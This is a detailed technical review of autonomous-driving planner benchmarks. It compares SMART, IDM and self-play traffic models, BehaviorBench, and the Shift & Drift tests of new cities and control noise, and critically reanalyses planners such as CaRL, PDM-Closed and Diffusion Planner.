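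Two measurements suggest that SMART traffic is more realistic than IDM traffic. Over eight seconds, SMART cars were on average 0.75 metres from the recorded cars' positions, compared with 9.60 metres for IDM cars. SMART also scored 0.76 for realism, against 0.62 for IDM, on the metric from a simulation contest run by the robotaxi company Waymo. SMART's advantage came from interactions and staying on the road, while the two models tied on how naturally the cars accelerate and turn.

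SMART is very likely more realistic than IDM, but the gap may be smaller than the reported 0.75 against 9.60. Hagedorn and colleagues took the IDM figure from earlier work, whereas Distelzweig and colleagues measured both models on Waymo recordings, using a smaller version of SMART. On interactive scenes, they measured 3.74 metres for SMART and 7.36 for IDM. SMART scored 0.74 for realism and IDM scored 0.67, on a scale where real recordings score 0.80. One model controlled every car in the realism test, so the test is weak evidence of how SMART cars respond to a planner that does something no human driver did.

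Distelzweig and colleagues also used SMART as a planner. In their interactive scenes, where SMART also controlled all the other cars, the ego vehicle caused a collision in 4.3% of the scenes and left the road in 6.8%. The larger nuPlan version may drive better, but a planner tested in SMART traffic will still sometimes meet a car that drives badly because of a model error.

### What happened to the scores in nuPlan

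Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners, including the replayed human path, on Val14 and on Test14-hard, which was selected from the scenes where PDM-Closed performed worst. The table shows some of the scores in SMART traffic and how they changed from those in IDM traffic.

| Planner | Val14 | Change | Test14-hard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 90 | −3 | 82 | −3 |
| PDM-Closed | 89 | −4 | 74 | −2 |
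| PDM-Hybrid | 89 | −4 | 72 | −4 |
| PLUTO | 84 | −3 | 69 | −7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 78 | −5 | 63 | −5 |
| GameFormer | 78 | −4 | 62 | −8 |
| IDM alone | 77 | 0 | 55 | −7 |
| PlanTF | 72 | −5 | 58 | −1 |
| UrbanDriver | 43 | −8 | 38 | −3 |
| Human driver's recorded path | 76 | −4 | 64 | −5 |

On Val14, the imitation-learned planners lost 5.17 points on average and the rule-based ones lost 2.0. On Test14-hard, the rule-based planners lost more, 4.5 points compared with 2.83. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that hand-written rules keep a planner steady in easy traffic but can't express the negotiation that hard traffic requires.

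The rule-based averages come from only two planners, which showed opposite patterns across the two test sets. Plain IDM lost nothing on Val14 and 7 points on Test14-hard. PDM-Closed, the better of the two planners, lost 4 points on Val14 and only 2 on Test14-hard, contrary to the conclusion. The result for imitation learning rests on more planners, and four of the six in that group lost less on Test14-hard than on Val14.

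Hagedorn and colleagues also write that IDM traffic distorts the ranking of planners, but their table shows little change in the ranking when SMART agents replace it. Apart from a few broken ties, planners only swapped places with their immediate neighbours. CaRL shared first place on Val14 with IDM traffic and leads by one point with SMART traffic. It already led on Test14-hard with IDM traffic.

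The differences between scene types are larger. In Val14's "changing lane" scenes, 10 of the 13 planners improved when SMART replaced IDM, and the average gain over all 13 was 1.5 points. Eight improved at the start of right turns, but only four did at the start of left turns. The plain IDM planner gained 12 points in pick-up and drop-off zones. When an IDM planner drives among IDM cars, neither reacts to the other until they are in the same lane. SMART cars can react to the planner earlier, but the planner still can't do the same for them.

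Hagedorn and colleagues take these gains to mean that many planners interact better than their IDM scores suggested. PDM-Closed's result makes this doubtful for lane changes, because the planner gained 1.8 points in those scenes while staying in its lane. More cooperative surrounding traffic can raise a planner's score even if the planner does not interact skilfully.

The heaviest losses came in scenes that required very little interaction with other traffic. Behind a long vehicle, 12 of the 13 planners lost points, and UrbanDriver lost 42. Most planners also lost around 10 points in stationary traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that IDM cars had made driving easier for the learned planners by leaving large gaps and yielding early. This explanation fits merging traffic better than a queue. Errors in the SMART traffic could also contribute, and Hagedorn and colleagues don't report a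 scene-by-scene check like the one Hallgarten and colleagues made for IDM.

### The human drive loses points too

On Val14, the replayed human path scores 94 with log replay, 80 with IDM cars and 76 with SMART cars. For the score to drop this much in SMART traffic, the SMART cars near the ego vehicle must often have ended up in different places than the real ones. This can happen even if SMART cars stay within 0.75 metres of the recorded ones on average, because parked and distant cars are easy to predict and bring the average down.

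Simulated traffic can move differently from the recording and still be realistic. A driver who waited at a junction in the recording might go first on another day, and the replayed path can't brake for that driver. We therefore can't use the replayed path's score to determine how much of a planner's drop in score comes from more interactive traffic and how much from unrealistic traffic.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced IDM with another learned model and got nearly the opposite result. Their model uses diffusion, the method behind Diffusion Planner, and updates the cars ten times a second. It controls only the vehicles that matter most to the ego vehicle, which it ranks by distance, relative speed and difference in heading. All others replay the recording. Here are some results on Test14-hard:

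| Planner | Score, IDM traffic | Score, nuPlan-R | Success rate | All-core pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver's recorded path | 69 | 86 | 92% | 79% |
| Diffusion Planner | 69 | 76 | 84% | 65% |
| PlanTF | 60 | 73 | 79% | 67% |
| PDM-Closed | 75 | 67 | 81% | 47% |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 67 | 80% | 47% |
| IDM alone | 62 | 57 | 68% | 43% |

Most learned planners scored higher on this set, and the rule-based ones scored lower. Peng and colleagues see this as evidence that their benchmark brings out the strengths of learned planners in interactive traffic. PlanTF gained 13 points here but lost 1 when Hagedorn and colleagues switched from IDM to SMART.

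A less flattering explanation is that nuPlan-R may partly measure what log replay measures. Imitation-learned planners do well when traffic unfolds as it did in the recording, and much of the traffic in nuPlan-R does. With pure log replay on Val14, PlanTF scores 85, Diffusion Planner 90 and the human path 94. On nuPlan-R's set of randomly chosen scenes, they score 85, 88 and 94. The scene sets differ, so the match could be a coincidence. Peng and colleagues do show that their traffic resembles real traffic more closely than IDM does, for instance in how often cars come close to colliding. Both learned traffic models therefore look more realistic than IDM, but tests with them give conflicting results on whether IDM traffic helps or hurts imitation-learned planners.

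nuPlan-R's two added measures are useful whichever traffic model is right. The success rate is the share of scenes with a score above zero, so it still can't separate a crash from a car that got stuck. The all-core pass rate is the share in which every core part of the score is above 0.5.

PlanTF scores 6 points higher than PDM-Closed on Test14-hard, even though its success rate is slightly lower, by the equivalent of about four scenes. Dividing each planner's score by its success rate gives its average over the scenes where it didn't score zero, which is 92 for PlanTF and 83 for PDM-Closed. PlanTF's lead therefore comes entirely from smoother, faster or better-spaced driving in scenes that both planners can handle.

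### Dense traffic and lane changes that may be impossible

Hagedorn and colleagues also ran interPlan's 30 lane-change scenes, where the route does require the ego vehicle to change lanes.

| Planner | Light: IDM → SMART | Medium: IDM → SMART | Dense: IDM → SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| PLUTO | 67 → 66 | 42 → 43 | 48 → 37 |
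| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| DTPP | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |

In dense traffic, CaRL fell from 66 to 29 and PDM-Closed from 62 to 46. In one scene that Hagedorn and colleagues illustrate, CaRL has to cross several lanes of dense traffic. It changes lanes suddenly inside the junction and hits a car whose driver had no reason to expect it. They conclude that learned planners fail abruptly when a situation is too far from their training, while rule-based planners fail gradually, for example by refusing to change lanes. CaRL learned to drive among IDM cars, which plausibly explains its drop.

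With only ten scenes per density, CaRL's 37-point drop could come from as few as four scenes. If scenes were equally likely to get better or worse under SMART, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. The other rows are erratic too. Diffusion Planner improved in dense traffic. With IDM cars, both CaRL and PlanTF scored much higher in dense traffic than in medium traffic, though their scores should have fallen if density simply made the task harder.

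PDM-Closed's drop from 62 points to 46 is also odd, because it earned the 62 by staying in its lane, which is safe at any traffic density. It must have lost nearly all its points in two or three scenes or a few points in many, and the lane change itself can't have been the problem in either case. If many of the dense merges are infeasible, as Hagedorn and colleagues believe, the test shows whether a planner gives up when it should, which matters for safety, but not whether it can merge in heavy traffic.

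### How BehaviorBench finds interactive scenes

Ten scenes per condition are too few to settle these questions. BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues published in May 2026, has 2,000 scenes and eight kinds of traffic. The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recordings from US cities. Half of them are a random sample, and the other half are the 1,000 scenes with the highest interactivity score:

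interactivity = λ × Σ wᵢ × min(cᵢ / τᵢ, 1)

Each cᵢ is a feature of the recorded scene, wᵢ is its weight, and τᵢ is the value at which the feature counts in full. The multiplier λ is 1 if reaching the destination requires a turn or a lane change, and 0.5 otherwise.

| Feature of the recording | Weight | Counts in full at |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's path | 0.30 | 4 |
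| Time steps with less than 3 seconds to a collision | 0.20 | 60 (6 seconds) |
| Changes in the ego vehicle's acceleration close to others | 0.15 | 60 |
| Changes in its steering close to others | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Road users within 40 metres at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the destination | 0.10 | 100 metres |

In an example left turn, two other paths cross the ego vehicle's path (0.15). For three seconds, the driver is within three seconds of a collision (0.10). The driver also changes speed by half the threshold (0.075) and steers enough for the full 0.15. Ten road users are nearby (0.10), and the destination is 60 metres away (0.06). The total is 0.635. The same figures on a straight route would give 0.32.

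This method avoids the main weakness of Test14-hard because it selects scenes by what the human driver faced, not by where one planner failed. But it isn't neutral, because doubling the score of scenes with a turn or lane change favours situations that PDM-Closed's design can't handle.

BehaviorBench scores a drive as zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its destination within about nine seconds. Otherwise the score is 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × alignment with the lane + 0.3 × closeness to its centre. The simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs yet.

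### Late or unsafe

With IDM traffic, PDM-Closed scored 63.91 on the random scenes and 24.11 on the interactive ones. The score fell mainly because the share of drives that reached the destination dropped from 68% to 25%. PDM-Closed mostly waits and runs out of time, which is a serious defect for passengers. But its rate of at-fault collisions barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.7%, and it left the road less often, so little of the 40-point drop comes from crashes.

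Four of the eight kinds of traffic each use a different method to control the other cars: IDM, SMART, log replay, or the PPO planner from the interPlan comparison, which learned by self-play, driving among copies of itself. The other four come from a second self-play network, which takes the weights of its reward as an input. With high weights on safety and a low speed limit it drives cautiously, and with other settings it drives normally or aggressively. Each style is one kind of traffic, and the last kind mixes all three.

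These are the results on the interactive scenes:

| Surrounding traffic | PDM-Closed: score | PDM-Closed: at-fault collisions | Self-play planner: score | Self-play planner: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 29 | 0.9% | 59 | 0.5% |
| IDM | 24 | 1.7% | 45 | 4.0% |
| SMART | 30 | 1.0% | 47 | 4.6% |
| Log replay | 21 | 3.1% | 37 | 21.2% |
| Aggressive | 21 | 3.4% | 46 | 3.6% |
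| Normal | 14 | 4.4% | 43 | 5.0% |
| Cautious | 8 | 6.9% | 40 | 5.1% |
| Mixed | 13 | 5.8% | 43 | 5.0% |

PDM-Closed did worst in cautious traffic, reaching its destination in only 9% of those scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues describe one cautious car that stays stopped at a junction entrance for the whole scene and another that reverses to make room for a turning car. Two very cautious cars can block each other, and a planner that never takes the initiative stays behind them.

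All five planners that Distelzweig and colleagues tested scored lower with SMART than with IDM on the random scenes and higher on the interactive ones. In the dispute over IDM, this fits the view of Hagedorn and colleagues that IDM makes ordinary driving look too easy and interaction too hard. Distelzweig and colleagues also used a different dataset, with far more scenes.

### Learning the habits of one's training partners

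The self-play planner scored 59.45 and caused a collision in 0.5% of scenes when driving among copies of itself, but it scored 37.07 and caused a collision in 21.2% of scenes when driving among replayed human traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to its training partners, meaning that it learned to rely on their particular behavior.

Part of the drop has other causes. PDM-Closed had no training partners, but its score also fell between the same two kinds of traffic, by 29% compared with 38% for the self-play planner. Replayed cars are harder for almost any planner because they never brake for the ego vehicle. The missing traffic lights may make this worse, since a planner that can't detect a red light will drive into recorded cross traffic that had a green light.

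The collision rates in IDM traffic are better evidence because IDM cars do brake for the ego vehicle. The self-play planner still caused eight times as many collisions among them as among its own copies, while PDM-Closed caused about twice as many. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested the planner at intervals during its 100 billion steps of training. Its collision rate was close to zero throughout against its own copies, but stayed about ten times higher against IDM cars and didn't steadily improve. A second planner, with a more detailed reward that also covered comfort and lane keeping, showed an even larger gap.

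*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a paper from June 2026, suggests why more practice may not help. The Waymo scenes used for training come from nine-second recordings in which cars rarely have to coordinate, so a self-play planner seldom practises the difficult moments. The paper proposes, as one remedy, replacing some of the planner's copies with a model that imitates human drivers.

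### GigaFlow's varied opponents

Self-play can also produce more varied opponents without any human data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GigaFlow, an Apple system in which every car gets its own random reward weights. Some cars drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few may drive against traffic. The network driving each car receives that car's weights but not those of the others. A planner can't rely on the car in the next lane to yield, because the same network yields under some weights and not under others.

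The resulting planner drove 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation, on altered versions of eight maps. Without further training, it beat the previous best results on nuPlan, the CARLA simulator and Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo recordings. It had 15 collisions in Val14's 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car and two to other cars that ran a red light. In Waymax, they found five avoidable at-fault collisions in 44,097 scenes. They were judging their own planner, but other teams found the same kinds of fault in nuPlan.

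These results show that a self-play planner can cope with IDM cars it never met in training, but not that it can cope with every kind of driver, since Val14 requires little interaction and the cars in both nuPlan and Waymax follow versions of IDM. The paper's most striking figure, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from a test in which the same network controlled all the other cars, with weights that put safety first. The planner in BehaviorBench also almost never crashes among its own copies, yet it coped much less well with IDM cars it hadn't met in training.

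Other teams have had mixed results with the approach. The planners in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which were trained in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, fell short of GigaFlow's results, partly because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that its self-play planner kept its gains against replayed traffic and against partners from separate training runs.

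Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of GigaFlow's idea on BehaviorBench in *CounterPlay*. They trained a planner with varied rewards for 100 billion steps, less than a tenth of GigaFlow's more than one trillion. On the interactive scenes, it scored 49 with IDM traffic (against 45 for the plain self-play planner), 59 with SMART (against 47) and 56 with log replay (against 37). Some of the gain came from better comfort and lane position, which determine the score of every completed drive but were ignored by the plain planner's reward. Varied opponents probably helped too, but the planner still scored 18 points lower among IDM cars than among copies of the plain self-play planner.

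Wei and colleagues then compared ways to train the planner for another billion steps. Ordinary self-play barely changed the average score over all eight kinds of traffic, from 58.5 to 58.7. Adding human driving data, in their adaptation of the June 2026 method, raised the average by 3 points on random scenes but hardly at all on interactive ones. Their own method goes back to a point before each failure, retries the scene in a more cautious or more aggressive style, and trains the planner to imitate retries that succeed without causing new harm to other cars. This raised the interactive average to 66.6, mostly because the planner completed drives that had previously run out of time.

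These methods rank differently by collision rate. The original planner caused a collision in 3.75% of the interactive scenes, averaged over the eight kinds of traffic. The retries reduced this to 2.57%, and the extra self-play, which had barely changed the score, reduced it to 2.17%.

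## New cities and noisy controls: the Shift &amp; Drift benchmark

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests planners in new cities and, separately, with an ego vehicle that responds imprecisely to its commands, whereas SMART and BehaviorBench changed how the other drivers behave. The benchmark, released in July 2026, covers five of the planners in the earlier comparisons. CaRL, the only one of the five trained by reinforcement learning, lost the fewest points in both tests, and Canevaro and colleagues attribute this to its training. An older result about imitation learning gives a reason to expect this advantage.

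### How small mistakes compound

An imitation-learned planner trains on the states that human drivers reached. If it drifts 30 centimetres to the left of where a human would be, the recordings contain few examples of cars in that position, so its next decision is more likely to be wrong. That decision may carry it further from the lane centre, where there are even fewer examples. Researchers call this compounding error.

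Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard bound. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps:

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

A nuPlan scene has 150 steps. A planner that makes one mistake per 1,000 steps in states the human driver visited would average 0.15 mistakes per scene if its mistakes did not affect later states. The bound allows an extra cost of 150² × 0.001 = 22.5, 150 times as much.

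The square comes from the worst case, in which the learner never recovers from a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that a first mistake at step t then spoils every step from t to the end. In the example, the planner would make a mistake in about 14% of scenes and lose an average of about 11 of the 150 steps per scene, half of what the bound allows. The loss can't exceed 150 steps, so the bound isn't useful once the error rate passes one in 150.

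If the expert could recover quickly from any of the learner's mistakes, the extra cost would grow only in proportion to T. This requires a low error rate in the states that the learner reaches. To achieve this, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, in which the learner drives, the expert labels each state with the action it would have taken, and the learner trains on the growing collection. DAgger can't be used with a finished recording, because nobody can ask the recorded drivers what they would have done in a different state, such as 30 centimetres further left.

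The bound also treats each action as right or wrong, which doesn't suit steering, because a planner never matches a human's steering exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that for continuous actions like steering, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the system being controlled is stable. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure can't rule this out, but *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* also reports that expert data with good coverage avoids the problem. The theory therefore allows an imitation-learned planner to fail badly after a small disturbance, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

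### How CaRL practises

CaRL trains on the states its own driving leads to. *CaRL* describes a network with only 2 million parameters that receives a top-down image of the scene, showing the road, the route, lane markings and other road users. The network outputs a probability distribution over acceleration and steering commands, without first producing a trajectory.

During training, the planner draws its commands at random from that distribution and the simulator carries them out. The training algorithm, PPO, then makes commands more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The scenes are 269,075 nuPlan recordings, each 15 seconds long. Traffic is either log replay or IDM, chosen with equal probability.

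The basic reward at each step is

reward = share of the route completed × penalty factors − terminal penalty

Each penalty factor is 1 while the planner follows the corresponding rule. The speeding factor falls to 0 as the car's speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it. Leaving the route's lanes sets the reward for that step to 0. Coming too close to a collision halves the reward for the rest of the scene. Colliding or driving off the road ends the scene, so the planner earns no further reward.

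Jaeger and colleagues found that this wasn't enough for nuPlan's short scenes, because a planner that had finished its route had no reward left to lose and learned to drive aggressively. They therefore gave 40% of the weight to the reward above and 60% to a constant bonus for every step survived. A faultless drive that completes the route earns 100 points, while one that is faultless until it crashes halfway through both the route and the scene earns about 50.

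Canevaro and colleagues evidently tested a second version of CaRL, which Jaeger and colleagues call "nuPlan tuned", since the Val14 scores match. This version trained for a billion steps instead of 500 million. Its reward weights progress, time to collision, speed and comfort 5:5:4:2, as nuPlan's own score does. The changes raised CaRL's Val14 score by about 2.5 points. Jaeger and colleagues recommend this reward only to people who want the highest nuPlan score, because it made driving worse in the CARLA simulator. They also write that they hadn't tested whether CaRL generalises to new towns.

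### From drone recordings to nuPlan scenes

Canevaro and colleagues took their new locations from a collection of drone recordings by the company DeepScenario. *Highly Accurate and Diverse Traffic Data* (2025) describes the collection as containing more than 175,000 trajectories from Germany and the United States. A drone records the whole junction, including road users that a recording car would have missed behind a van. This removes one fault of ordinary nuPlan scenes, in which a planner that leaves the human driver's path may drive through space that looks empty only because the recording car missed what was there.

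The recordings have no ego vehicle, so the software chooses one from the recorded cars. It cuts the recordings into overlapping 18-second windows and accepts any car that exceeds 1 m/s and whose bounding box never overlaps another road user's. Each accepted car becomes the ego vehicle in a separate scene, with 3 seconds of history and 15 seconds to drive. The software then replays the car's recorded drive and discards the scene if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Finally, a person checks the remaining scenes and corrects the routes.

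This left 1,182 scenes, which Canevaro and colleagues call DeepPlan: 490 from Sindelfingen, 206 from Stuttgart, 205 from Munich, 180 from San Francisco and 101 from Berlin. *DeepUrban* (2026) describes DeepScenario sites in four of these cities, and the DeepPlan scenes there probably come from the same sites. The Munich site is a junction beside a pedestrian area, with crowds and jaywalking. The Sindelfingen site is a parking area where people drive irregularly. The Stuttgart and San Francisco sites are more conventional junctions.

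One window can supply several scenes, and neighbouring windows overlap by 6 seconds, so the count of 1,182 overstates the amount of independent traffic in the test. If each city contributes one or a few sites, DeepPlan gives precise scores for a handful of places but much weaker evidence about new cities in general.

### Scores in the new cities

None of the planners received any training on the new scenes. These are the scores with log replay:

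| Planner | Val14 | All DeepPlan | Sindelfingen | Munich | Stuttgart | Berlin | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.87 | 72.57 | 73.5 | 57.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 86.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 48.07 | 27.2 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 54.6 | 77.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 37.49 | 49.2 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 36.74 | 11.9 | 45.6 | 55.4 | 62.0 | 59.5 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 34.00 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 44.1 | 40.3 |
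| Human driver's recorded path | 96.39 | 90.71 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 85.0 | 94.0 |

The five planners' scores span less than 10 points on Val14 but nearly 39 on DeepPlan. Diffusion Planner lost 52 points overall and 68 in Munich. Canevaro and colleagues attribute the Munich drop to complex pedestrian interactions that were missing from the planner's training data.

As on interPlan, unfamiliarity can't explain the whole drop in scores, because PDM-Closed has no training data and still lost 45 points. PDM-Closed follows lanes and shifts by up to a metre, which is a poor method for a car park, and it scored only 27 in Sindelfingen. That city supplies 41% of the scenes, and without it CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed shrinks from 24.5 points to about 9. In the Munich crowds, the hardest place for CaRL, the two planners nearly tie.

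Foreign driving habits don't easily explain why Diffusion Planner scored only 37 in San Francisco and PlanTF 40, since three of nuPlan's four cities are American. Traffic lights may be part of the reason. *Highly Accurate and Diverse Traffic Data* lists adding signal information as future work, so the planners probably had no data on whether a light was red, the same gap as in BehaviorBench. With IDM cars, which can brake for a car that runs a red light, the San Francisco scores rose to 59 for Diffusion Planner, to 69 for PlanTF and from 60 to 88 for PLUTO. This fits the explanation, although IDM traffic could also be easier for other reasons.

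Some of the Munich collisions may be artefacts, because nuPlan's replayed pedestrians don't react to the car. A real crowd would make way for a slowly moving car, or at least stop walking into it. Other collisions look like real planning errors. In a right turn that Canevaro and colleagues illustrate, Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed keep driving into a dense group of pedestrians, while CaRL and PLUTO wait.

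### More progress, and more collisions

Canevaro and colleagues write that CaRL maintains both safety and progress under these changes. Its lead over PDM-Closed comes from progress. With log replay, both planners avoided at-fault collisions in 89.25% of scenes, but CaRL covered at least 20% of the human's distance in 91% of scenes, compared with only 67% for PDM-Closed. nuPlan gives a planner zero for any scene in which it falls short of that distance.

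With reactive traffic, CaRL is clearly ahead on the total and behind on collisions:

| Planner | DeepPlan score, reactive traffic | Scenes without an at-fault collision | Scenes with enough progress | Average share of the human's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 70.3 | 84.4% | 93.2% | 84% |
| PLUTO | 63.0 | 89.3% | 82.6% | 61% |
| PDM-Closed | 50.0 | 90.1% | 67.9% | 53% |
| PlanTF | 49.4 | 83.8% | 75.2% | 59% |
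| Diffusion Planner | 49.4 | 72.0% | 90.1% | 74% |

CaRL caused a collision in 15.6% of the scenes and PDM-Closed in 9.9%, a difference of about 67 scenes. Someone choosing a planner to drive among pedestrians might well prefer PDM-Closed, which scored 50 points.

That comparison is a little unfair to CaRL, because a car that hardly moves has fewer chances to hit anything. Dividing the collision rate by the average progress gives almost the same figure for both planners, about one collision for every 5.4 complete human drives, which is terrible for drives of 15 seconds. This measure is rough, since it averages shares of progress and ignores that some metres are more dangerous than others, but it suggests that the two planners collide about equally often per metre.

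PLUTO complicates the contrast between training methods. Its network learned by imitation, but when IDM cars replaced the recorded ones, it scored 7 points below CaRL and had fewer collisions. Its score rose from 37 to 63 with that change, almost entirely because it started moving in more scenes. Its rule-based check may account for much of its performance, but Canevaro and colleagues didn't test the network without it.

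### Looser limits for a narrower street

The DeepPlan scores use nuPlan's formula with looser limits. A corner of the car may be up to 3 metres outside the drivable area, instead of 0.3. The score drops to zero if the car drives more than 10 metres, rather than 6, against traffic within a second. The minimum time to collision falls from 1 second to 0.5, and the planner may brake, accelerate and jerk harder before it loses its comfort points.

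Canevaro and colleagues made these changes because the default limits reduced the human drive's score from about 90 to 65. They judged that most of the new violations were safe manoeuvres in tight, shared streets. This is plausible, and a score that so often marks down good human driving would be hard to use. But 3 metres is roughly the width of a traffic lane, and in a pedestrian area people may be standing just outside the drivable area. A planner that drives there now loses points only if it hits or nearly hits someone.

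The change also means that the drops from Val14 compare scores under strict limits with scores under looser ones. CaRL's fall from 93.87 to 72.57 would probably be larger if the limits were the same. It is less clear whether CaRL would keep its lead. It sometimes uses the oncoming lane to pass a parked vehicle or avoid a pedestrian, and even under the looser limits it scored slightly lower than PDM-Closed for driving direction. Some of those manoeuvres would score zero under the default limit. Canevaro and colleagues report the effect of the defaults only for the human drive.

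### Two kinds of noise

Canevaro and colleagues then left the scenes alone and disturbed the ego vehicle's controls. At every step, the simulator adds a random error to the acceleration and another to the steering rate, which is how fast the wheels turn to a new angle. With independent noise, each error is a fresh draw from a normal distribution:

applied command = planner's command + εₖ, with εₖ ~ N(0, σ²)

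The correlated noise follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each error starts from the previous one:

applied command = planner's command + xₖ

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + θ(μ − xₖ)Δt + σ√Δt · zₖ, with zₖ ~ N(0, 1)

The long-term mean μ is 0 and θ is 2 per second. With nuPlan's time step Δt of 0.1 seconds, the error shrinks by a fifth at each step and new random noise is added. An error to the left therefore tends to stay on the left for about half a second. Canevaro and colleagues compare the independent noise to mechanical jitter and the correlated noise to crosswind or misaligned wheels. The comparison with misaligned wheels is loose, because they would always pull the car to the same side.

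At the highest of three levels, σ is 1.5 m/s² for acceleration and 0.3 radians (17 degrees) per second for steering. Both kinds of noise use the same σ but differ in size, because the standard deviation of the correlated error settles at about σ/√(2θ), which is σ/2 for θ = 2.

Correlated errors can push the car further off course than independent ones, even though they are smaller, because successive errors add up before they change sign. If the planner did not correct its steering for two seconds at the highest noise level, independent errors would largely cancel, typically leaving the wheels about 8 degrees from the intended angle. Correlated errors would typically leave them about 11 degrees off.

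### Who stays in the lane

These are the Val14 scores with log replay at the highest noise level, averaged over three runs:

| Planner | No noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.87 | 88.40 | 87.08 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 76.46 | 70.45 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 67.87 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 63.40 | 52.90 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 51.97 | 42.69 |

All five planners scored lower with correlated noise, and the same happened with reactive traffic. PlanTF's 9-point difference is well beyond the variation between runs. Diffusion Planner's scores had a standard deviation of 7.5 points across runs, so the size of its difference is uncertain, and CaRL's 1.3-point difference could be chance. At the lowest noise level, no planner lost more than 6 points under log replay.

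In one example, Diffusion Planner slides away from the lane centre over several seconds and crosses into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stays in the middle. Compounding error should produce this kind of drift. PDM-Closed is again a useful baseline, since it learned nothing from human drivers and still lost 22 points to correlated noise. PlanTF lost 42 and Diffusion Planner 37, so imitation learning may explain the extra 15 to 20 points, but hardly the whole loss.

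CaRL's loss of about 7 points may come entirely from uncomfortable rather than dangerous driving. Comfort is worth 2/16 of the score, so a planner that failed the comfort check in every scene and did everything else perfectly would lose 12.5 points. Canevaro and colleagues publish only total scores for the noise test, so we can't tell how many of the lost points come from jerky rides and how many from collisions.

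CaRL had two advantages over the other four planners here. It was trained with random errors in acceleration and steering, because that is how it explores. It also controls the vehicle directly, while the others pass a trajectory to nuPlan's standard controller. Jaeger and colleagues found that this controller scores 93.5 when it follows the human's path without noise, and that a more accurate one scores 96.2. The controller may therefore account for some of the points that the other planners lost to noise.

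Canevaro and colleagues also ran the noise test on DeepPlan and concluded that noise and new cities make each other worse, but in their results noise lowered scores less on DeepPlan than on Val14. Correlated noise at the highest level lowered PlanTF's score by 42 points on Val14 and 11 on DeepPlan, and CaRL's by 7 and 4. A planner that already scores zero in a scene can't lose more points there. CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed did grow on DeepPlan, from 24.5 points without noise to 27.7 with it.

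### Does reinforcement learning deserve the credit?

Canevaro and colleagues suggest three reasons for CaRL's results in the new cities: its reward matches the score, it learned to recover from mistakes by exploring, and it trained in two kinds of traffic. The match with the score is a reason for caution about the totals. But it can't explain the results by itself, because PDM-Closed also picks its trajectories with a close copy of the score and did far worse.

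The test includes only one reinforcement-learned planner, CaRL, so we can't separate the effect of its training method from those of its other features, such as its picture-like input, direct control and billion steps of practice. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effects of reward design, closed-loop training and flexibility remains an open problem. CaRL's fall from 66 to 29 in dense lane changes with SMART traffic also suggests that it isn't robust to every change.

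Other planners trained by reinforcement learning have transferred less well. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained five standard methods on scenes from nuPlan's Boston recordings and tested them on Waymo's. Compared with the same methods trained on Waymo scenes, four of the five reached their destination less often, and all five had higher penalties for collisions and leaving the road. For one method trained and tested on Waymo scenes, fairly slight noise in the simulated lidar raised that penalty from about 2 to over 10. These planners trained for under 4 million steps, so the results may reflect the lack of CaRL's scale, but they do show that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to make a planner robust.

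DriveRL, a newer planner from the carmaker Xiaomi, would be a good second candidate for DeepPlan. According to *DriveZero* (2026), it was trained entirely by reinforcement learning and scores 95.2 on Val14 and 90.0 on Test14-hard with log replay, higher than CaRL on both. On the hard test of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans and includes scenes where the car starts from a displaced position, it scored 55.6, one point below PDM-Closed.

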